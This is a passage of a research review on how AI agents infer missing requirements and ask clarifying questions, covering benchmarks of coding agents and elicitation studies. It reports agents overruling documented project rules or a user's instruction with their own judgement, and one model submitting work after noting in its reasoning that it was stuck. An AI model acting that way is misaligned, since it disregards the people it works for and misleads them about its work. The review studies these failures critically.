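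False beliefs can also lead people to leave outcomes out. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto a table won't tell it to stay off. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm looks for such omissions by asking what the reward function would have led the person to expect. It assumes that the person's beliefs are already known, and it considers only states that the agent must reach or must avoid. It works in three steps:

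1. Using the person's beliefs, it finds the states that every best plan visits and the states that no best plan visits. It treats the former as possibly required and the latter as possibly forbidden.
2. Using the facts, it looks for a plan that visits all the possibly required states and avoids all the possibly forbidden ones.
3. If there is no such plan, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

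Suppose the sender asks only for speed, believing that the motorway never ices over. The sender expects the agent to take the motorway and deliver the parcel intact. Using the motorway is therefore possibly required, while the town road and a broken parcel are possibly forbidden. On an icy day, the agent can't be certain of meeting all these conditions, so it asks whether it must use the motorway, avoid the town road and keep the parcel intact. If the sender says that only the last is necessary, the agent takes the town road. The sender has to recognise that a broken parcel would be bad, but doesn't have to think of it unprompted.

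Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid map, with up to 144 squares. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the map, and took less than four minutes. An earlier method that asks about side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but this comparison is unfair to the original method because the researchers replaced its probabilities with fixed rewards and penalties, and the agent could not ask questions.

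The algorithm is guaranteed not to violate any expectations as long as its assumptions hold. In the tests, it had a correct model of the person's beliefs, and the answers to its questions came from the list of goal and forbidden states. Real people might answer some questions wrongly, and someone would first have to find out what they believe.

### Incomplete instructions to coding agents

An agent built on a language model may be able to fill in missing requirements by examining the project it is working on. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) measures how well current models do this. It distinguishes three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are those in the user's instructions. The true requirements are the conditions the finished work has to meet, whether or not the user knows about them. The inferred requirements are the agent's current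 estimate of the true ones, based on the instructions and whatever it finds in the project.

The researchers first examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56 per cent of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The researchers judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later, though some of these only from errors and test results that appeared during the session. The other 48 per cent had to come from the user.

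The main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, the shop has usually charged the customer already and only the reply was lost. We can write the problem as a consequence table.

| | Payment did not go through | Payment went through, reply lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay again after a timeout** | Charged once | Charged twice |
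| **Check the record, pay again only if needed** | Charged once | Charged once |

The user had only the left-hand column in mind. The agent can find the other column in the logs, and it can assume with little need to ask that customers should not pay twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the project's files, records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers none of them in 39 per cent of the tasks, one of them in half, and two in the rest. A language model plays a user who knows only part of what is needed. If a delivery fails, the user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four deliveries in all.

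They ran 12 models, eight of which they class as frontier models, under three conditions. In one, the agent received complete instructions. In the other two, it received partial instructions and was told either to follow them literally or to treat them as evidence. "Success" is the percentage of tasks where the work met all five requirements, and "score" is the average percentage of requirements met.

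| Model | Success, complete instructions | Success, partial, first delivery | Success, partial, after up to four | Score, partial, literal | Score, partial, as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 34.7 | 68.8 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 69.4 |
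| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 66.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 30.6 | 55.3 |

Even when the prompt told the models to treat the instructions as evidence, their success on the first delivery was 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with complete ones. Success is a strict measure, since missing one requirement in five counts as failure, but their scores also fell by 23 to 43 points, which is a large loss.

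Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher on first delivery when prompted to treat their instructions as evidence than when prompted to execute them literally. However, the literal prompt forbids the agent to infer requirements from the project's documents and records. The gain therefore measures the effect of inference, but probably overstates how much adding the new prompt would improve an ordinary agent. Scores from repeated runs with two of the models varied by much less than these gains. None of the eight models came from Anthropic or Google.

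Feedback mostly helped the models fix the problem the user had just reported. By the next delivery, they had fixed 37 to 59 per cent of reported violations, but at most 18 per cent of the remaining unreported ones. In one task, the user asked for a nightly check of server settings and later complained of duplicate records. GPT-5.6-Luna changed how it identified records, which also met a requirement that nobody had mentioned, and it later met all five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed the duplicates the user had seen but missed another symptom of the same fault, and it later delivered unchanged work twice.

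Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode, in which the agent had to investigate and write a plan before it could edit anything. None of the three models succeeded more often, although the score rose by 4.3 points for GPT-5.6-Luna. It fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The researchers tried only one simple design, so a better plan mode might help more.

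Finally, they examined 100 failed attempts at tasks with partial instructions, drawn from all 12 models.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a check that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
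| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had worked | 4 |
| Got stuck, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five causes account for 72 of the failures and concern the use of evidence. In many of these cases, the agent had the relevant information but ignored or overruled it. Most of the small models' failures were of the last kind, so they reveal little about inference.

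The benchmark covers only part of the problem of inferring what people want. The project fixes the requirements before the agent starts, and human reviewers checked that the available evidence pointed to one correct behaviour. This works for problems like double charges, which no shop owner wants. But no record at the courier's depot shows whether the sender would accept a 10 per cent risk of breakage to save 15 minutes, so somebody has to ask about trade-offs like that.

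The simulated user is another limitation. In a check of 150 regenerated messages, 96 per cent matched what the user was supposed to have seen. But real users may express only part of what they believe or bring up requirements gradually, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Overriding what the person said

An agent that is allowed to look beyond its instructions may wrongly decide that the person didn't mean them. Suppose the sender says "take the town road" because the recipient's daughter will meet the van there. The agent infers that the sender is worried about ice, sees that the motorway is dry and takes the motorway. An agent that followed the instruction literally would have taken the town road, as the sender wanted. The 25 agents that replaced a documented rule with their own show that current models make a similar mistake, although they overruled the project's documents, not a direct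 order.

A confident agent can also be hard to correct. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and each has one block left. The person wants a shape that needs a block at the side next. The robot also considers another shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. It initially gives the person's real goal a 30 per cent chance.

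If the person places a block at the side, the robot raises that chance to at most 46 per cent, because someone who wanted the other shape might have made the same move. It then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and makes the same mistake, which no move by the person can prevent.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side indicates the shape the person wants. They prove that, for a certain class of tasks, the robot can identify the goal in one move by reasoning this way. The assumption may mislead the robot if the person isn't trying to signal, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it still gives the person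 more control. The example also leaves out the easiest correction, telling the robot to stop. An agent that infers goals should obey that command without first working out whether the person means it.

Defenders of inference can also reply that the agent should ask before it departs from an instruction. One question would have revealed why the sender chose the town road. But an agent that is confident and wrong has no reason to ask, and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely requested the constraints they lacked. If a separate interviewer asks questions before the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to notice its own uncertainty. Questions also fail when the person doesn't know the answer. In that case, the simulated user in Liu and colleagues' benchmark says so and tells the agent to investigate the project.

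Scope limits restrict what an agent may do with its conclusions. In the server task, the user let the agent edit one file and told it to leave another alone. The agent could infer what the nightly check had to do, but that didn't give it permission to change the rest of the system. A stricter rule would let an agent infer additional restrictions on an instruction but never remove any. Under that rule, a delivery agent could avoid the motorway because the parcel might break, but it couldn't use the motorway if the sender had ruled it out.

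That rule causes problems when the instruction is mistaken. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the user suggests splitting database text at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. Following the suggestion would produce broken code. Rather than override the user, the agent could show them a value that the suggested method would split in two, and ask before using a different method.

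The agent can also start with steps that are easy to undo. The benchmark lets agents run experiments in an isolated copy of the project, where a wrong guess does no damage. A delivery agent that is unsure about the porcelain could pad the box while it waits for the sender to reply. In the payment case, the shop can refund a second charge, but only after someone notices it. The agent can first check whether the customer needs to pay again by reading the payment record, which doesn't alter anything.

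## Tests of whether elicitation reduces misspecification

An agent that asks about breakages before it sets off should serve the sender better than one that has to guess. Comparing the two would test this, but an interview both organises the person's wishes and usually gives the agent more facts. If an agent breaks fewer parcels after a ten-question interview, the questions may have been good ones, or the sender may have mentioned the porcelain only because they had ten more chances to speak. To separate the effect of structure from that of extra information, an experimenter would need a second group of senders who answer ten casual questions.

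Bond, Carlson and Keeney made this kind of comparison between different requests for more objectives, but their experiments produced only lists, which no agent acted on. The studies below come closer to an agent's actual objective, though most had less control over the questions.

### Goals against reward functions

Rani and colleagues tested whether people state an objective more accurately as a goal or as a reward function. Fifteen people watched videos of three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a battery-powered car fetching a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal by choosing from a list of six or seven facts about the scene, and a reward function by giving scores to pairs of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase. The researchers counted a goal as correct if it matched the facts that the task in the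 video was meant to achieve. They checked each reward function by computing the best behaviour under it and comparing that behaviour with the video.

The researchers expected people to do better with goals, but in the main study people got reward functions right far more often. In two follow-up studies with different participants, people did about equally well with both.

| Study | Objectives of each kind | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
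|---|---|---|---|
| Main study (15 people, three tasks) | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show which facts stop being true (5 people, three tasks) | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions (15 people, suitcase task) | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The scoring in the main study somewhat favoured reward functions, because the researchers counted underspecified reward functions as correct but underspecified goals as incorrect. Without the underspecified ones, 38 per cent of the reward functions were correct, still twice the figure for goals. The researchers report no significance test for these percentages, and the 45 objectives of each kind came from only 15 people.

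The most frequent mistake was listing an intermediate step as part of the end state. People who had watched the robot carry a suitcase and put it down would include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal, so no plan could satisfy the whole goal. About three quarters of the wrong goals contained an incorrect fact, and apparently only one of the 37 failed because it left something out. The results table contradicts the paper's text by labeling all 37 as incomplete. A reward function tolerates this kind of mistake better, because it can give points for both picking up the suitcase and putting it down.

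People asked for outcomes will therefore often describe a procedure. The sender of the parcel might list "loaded in the van" next to "at the recipient's door". Keeney's question of why an item matters would show that loading the van is a means. An interviewer could also ask whether each item has to hold at the end, throughout, or only for a moment. In the follow-up with the changed videos, people saw which facts had stopped being true, and 73 per cent of their goals were correct. This suggests that a little help of this kind improves goals considerably, though with five participants the true figure could be a good deal lower.

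Rani and colleagues interpret the follow-up without actions as evidence that actions had helped people write reward functions. Their figures don't support this well, because people wrote correct reward functions more often without actions (67 per cent) than with them (47 per cent), although only on one task.

People strongly preferred goals to reward functions. In the main study, they took 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 to specify a reward function, and they rated the mental demand at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for reward functions on a scale from 0 to 20. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier. They also rated their own performance higher with goals, at 14.2 against 10.2, assuming that a higher rating means better performance, which would fit with their finding goals easier. A sender who finds it quick and easy to state an outcome may still state it wrongly.

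Recognising the right behaviour was much easier than describing it. Another 15 people read a correct objective and chose which of three videos fitted it. They were right 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with reward functions. A designer could therefore show the person what an agent would do under the stated objective before it acts.

The study isolates the effect of the objective's form, because each person had the same information for both forms. It doesn't test structured questioning, because nobody interviewed the participants. They were describing behaviour in a video rather than something they wanted themselves. The list of facts on the screen worked like a master list, which probably explains why they included too much, while Bond's students, who started from a blank page, included too little.

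### Questions before a formal specification

A formal specification of a program, like a list of outcomes, describes the result without prescribing how to compute it. Its precondition limits the inputs the program has to handle, and its postcondition is a statement that must be true of the result. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clarifying questions improve such specifications on 189 tasks, using the proof-checking system Lean 4. A specification passed if it was valid Lean code and an automatic evaluator could confirm that it agreed with the correct one. In particular, the postcondition had to accept right results and reject wrong ones. A postcondition that accepts wrong results is underspecified.

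In the control condition, a language model wrote the specification directly from a short task description. In the other condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first identified which choices the description left open, asked up to three or up to ten questions, and wrote a fuller description in English. The control condition's model then translated this description into Lean. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.6 played the developer who answered the questions. It could see the correct specification and its tests, and could explain them in ordinary language but not share any code.

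| Model that wrote the Lean code | Passed without questions | Change with up to 3 questions | Change with up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | −2.6 points (p = 0.58) | −4.2 points (p = 0.37) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | +6.3 points (p = 0.065) | +6.3 points (p = 0.073) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | +4.8 points (p = 0.11) | +4.8 points (p = 0.15) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | +0.5 points (p = 1.0) | −3.2 points (p = 0.50) |

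The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect. None of the eight p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But 189 tasks are too few to detect a small gain reliably, so this is not good evidence that questions are useless. For GPT-5.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 12.7 points.

More task results changed than the small totals suggest. With up to three questions, GPT-5.6 passed 24 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously passed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 19 and lost 18. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once and a language model can produce different code each time.

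Much of the loss occurred after the questions, when the model translated a longer description into Lean. With up to three questions, 147 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's specifications were valid code, down from 162. Among the valid ones, the share that passed rose from 70 to 74 per cent, although this compares different sets of tasks. The postconditions declined most. With up to ten questions, 19 fewer passed the test for rejecting wrong results and 15 fewer the test for accepting right ones. The case for structured elicitation depends on the additional wants reaching the agent's objective, and here many apparently didn't.

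Individual tasks show both effects. In one, GPT-5.6's original postcondition accepted 1 as the average of 1 and 0, while the version written after the questions required the exact result of whole-number division, which is 0. In another, the original postcondition required exactly the right filtered list, but the version written after the questions set looser conditions on which items the list contained, so it accepted wrong answers.

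Some of the gains had little to do with learning what the developer wanted. In one task, the original description already made clear that the program should find the longest prefix shared by two lists of characters, and the evaluator found no error in the specification that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from it. But the evaluator couldn't decide six of the 16 tests of the postcondition, and Allaham and colleagues count an undecided test as a failure. The interviewing model then asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what each one was. The simulated developer described all five, and the new version passed because it was easier for the evaluator to check. An ordinary user who knew what the program should do could hardly have answered the question about conditions.

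The experiment doesn't separate the effects of structure and information. The questioning condition added an analysis of the task, answers from someone who knew the solution, and a longer description. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared their questions with a fixed or generic set put to the same developer. A control in which the model analysed and rewrote the description without any answers would have shown how much the answers contributed. The condition with the larger question limit isn't a clean test of a longer interview either, because the model chose when to stop and asked only about seven questions on average.

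### Interviews with people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had language models interview people about topics such as the articles they would like to read and their moral judgements. People's preferences aren't recorded anywhere to check against, so the researchers tested how well a model could then predict the same person's decisions in new cases. The predictions were often better after an interview than after the person had written instructions or labelled examples. People also reported that the interview took less effort and brought up things they had not thought of.

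That result supports the claim that questions can reveal wants that people would otherwise omit. The additional information came from the people themselves, not the experimenters, so it was part of the benefit. But the models improvised their questions, so the result supports interviewing in general rather than any fixed procedure. Predicting a person's choices is also easier than acting on them, since an agent must turn the answers into a plan and carry it out.

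It is hard to measure what an interview misses when nobody knows everything the person wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from a detailed description of an image and deleting a known number of details. The researchers train an assistant by rewarding it for the value of the details its questions recover. The assistant can't ask about everything because the simulated users may run out of patience. The researchers then evaluate the trained assistant with real users.

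Deleting details from a finished description guarantees that there is something to recover, but the method can't cover wants that people form only while answering questions. It would still allow a good test of whether structured questioning helps. Researchers could delete the same details for everyone, hold the number of questions constant, and compare a fixed procedure with questions that a model improvises.

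*Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, presents a benchmark for the earliest stage of a software project, when the user has only a vague idea. An agent has to turn the idea into a structured specification that fits the user's preferences. It can consult the user's past conversations and ask questions for a fixed number of rounds, so it can't score higher just by asking for longer. But agents also differ in what they learn from old conversations and how well they write specifications, so a better score doesn't show that an agent asked better questions.

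### Coding agents that can ask

Coding tasks make it easier to check whether an agent did what the user wanted, because researchers can run tests on the finished program. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of problems in real software. They gave six models the full report, the shortened report, or the shortened report and a simulated user to question. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report.

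All six models solved significantly more problems, up to 74 per cent more, when they asked the user questions than when they worked from the shortened report alone. They still did worse than with the full report. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

In this experiment, the instructions required the models to ask questions. When asking was optional, most models either rarely asked when they needed to or asked about complete and shortened reports alike. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when its instructions stressed that questions were critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly deciding whether to ask 89 per cent of the time when given the same instructions.

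Asking probably helps more here than it would with real users. GPT-4o removed more technical detail, such as error messages, than people usually leave out of an incomplete report. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. The full report did not include this, so an agent that asked questions could get more information than one given the full report.

In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 always asked three questions from the same template, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 adapted its questions to the problem. The two gained almost exactly the same amount of information, measured by comparing what the agent had before and after the questions, yet Haiku solved 27 per cent of the problems and Sonnet 40 per cent. A fixed template may therefore collect as much information as tailored questions, and the difference in results may come from how well each model used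 it. This is only an observation about two models that differ in many other ways. Testing it would have required giving the same model both kinds of questions.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need to ask. It contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, which can be missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent can send questions to a tool that holds the answers. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and releases an answer only if the question is about one of them.

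With all the information supplied, the four models tested passed 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for missing information, they passed 5 to 39 per cent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 per cent of the software tasks. The best database result came from Claude Opus 4.6, which asked about 61 per cent of the gaps. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

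The size of this drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that models nearly always failed without help and usually passed with full information. An agent also had to fill every gap in a task to pass, so one that filled three gaps out of four counts as failing, even though those three answers would often be useful in ordinary work.

Trinh and colleagues also ran a test relevant to interviews held before the work starts. They had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions from the task description alone, without looking at the database. It asked about only 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could look. Many gaps become visible only when the agent sees the database. For instance, if a database has seven similar columns of ratings, the request could refer to any of them.

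The benchmark arguably rules out some of structured elicitation's best questions. Keeney would ask what a terrible result would look like, and a real user might reply with a requirement nobody had thought to ask about. The tool would probably return "irrelevant question", because it releases information only in response to questions aimed at a particular gap. The researchers also designed the gaps to emerge during the work. The low figure is therefore good evidence that an initial interview misses technical details, but weak evidence that it misses the outcomes a person cares about.

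Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Of all the experiments with coding agents, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the questions, because the source of the answers stayed the same and the training rewarded only the asking. It shows that better questions can lead to better work, although the model learned its own way of asking rather than following a fixed procedure.

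### Early and late answers

A good question may still come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing without letting the agents ask anything. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and sent it to the agent after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the task normally took. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information concerned the goal, meaning what the agent was supposed to deliver.

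| When the agent learned the missing part of the goal | Short tasks with software tools | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For the short tasks, the information had lost most of its value by the time agents were 30 per cent of the way through. For code repair, it was still useful near the end, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a file more easily than it can undo a series of actions. Each figure comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model, which probably explains why the code-repair figures go up and down. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, timing made no clear difference, but agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

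In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tests, an agent that learned a missing rule or limit after 90 per cent of the steps had a 0.68 chance of success, compared with 0.56 if it never learned it. This contradicts the claim in their summary that information of any kind does more harm than good if it arrives after the halfway point. The claim fits some of the short tasks better. When the agents had not been told which data to use, their chance of success was 0.25 with a message at 90 per cent, compared with 0.33 without any message.

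This design involved no questions, so it isolates the value of information and its timing from the quality of the questions, but it can't test whether structured questions work. It still strengthens the case for asking about the goal before the agent starts, particularly because the agents didn't ask early on their own. In 300 separate sessions of office work with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

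Gulati's results support asking early, while Trinh's show that an agent can't identify many gaps until it has begun work. These findings are compatible if the early and late questions concern different things. The sender knows before the trip that the porcelain must survive, and the agent needs to know this before choosing a road. The agent needs to know whether to leave the box with a neighbour only if nobody answers the door, so it can ask then. A sensible procedure would settle the outcomes and main trade-offs first and let the agent ask about details later.

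### Users who know all the answers

Most of these experiments idealise the user. Liu and colleagues point out that in a line of benchmarks, the user knows every requirement and supplies whatever the agent asks for. Similarly, the simulated user in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) draws on the full report of a software problem. Such tests show whether an agent asks for missing information and uses the answer, but not whether a real person would have known the answer, remembered to mention it or given the same answer a week later. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) moves towards more realistic users by testing agents under miscommunication and changing user intentions.

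A direct test of structured elicitation would use people with real wishes. Some would write instructions unaided, some would answer casual questions, and the rest would answer an equal number of questions from a fixed procedure. The same agent would then work for all of them, and each person would judge the result without knowing how the agent compared with others. Any improvement from casual questions over unaided instructions would show the benefit of giving people more chances to speak, and any further improvement from the fixed procedure would be due to its structure. None of the studies in the table made this comparison.

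| Study | Comparison | Who answered the questions | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues, main study | Goals against reward functions | No questions; 15 people wrote both | Correct objectives | 18% of goals, 47% of reward functions |
| Rani and colleagues, follow-ups | Goals against reward functions | No questions; 5 and 15 people wrote both | Correct objectives | 73% against 67%; 67% against 67% |
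| Allaham and colleagues | Up to 3 or 10 questions against none | Simulated developer with the correct specification | Specifications that passed every check | −4.2 to +6.3 points, none significant at 5% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Compulsory questions against none | Simulated user with the full report | Software problems solved | Up to 74% more |
| Trinh and colleagues | Optional questions against full information | Tool with stored answers | Tasks passed within three attempts | 51 to 81 points lower |
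| Gulati and colleagues, missing goals | Information after 10% of the steps against none | No questions; automatic message | Chance of success within three attempts | 0.78 against 0.40 (short tasks); 0.86 against 0.46 (code repair) |
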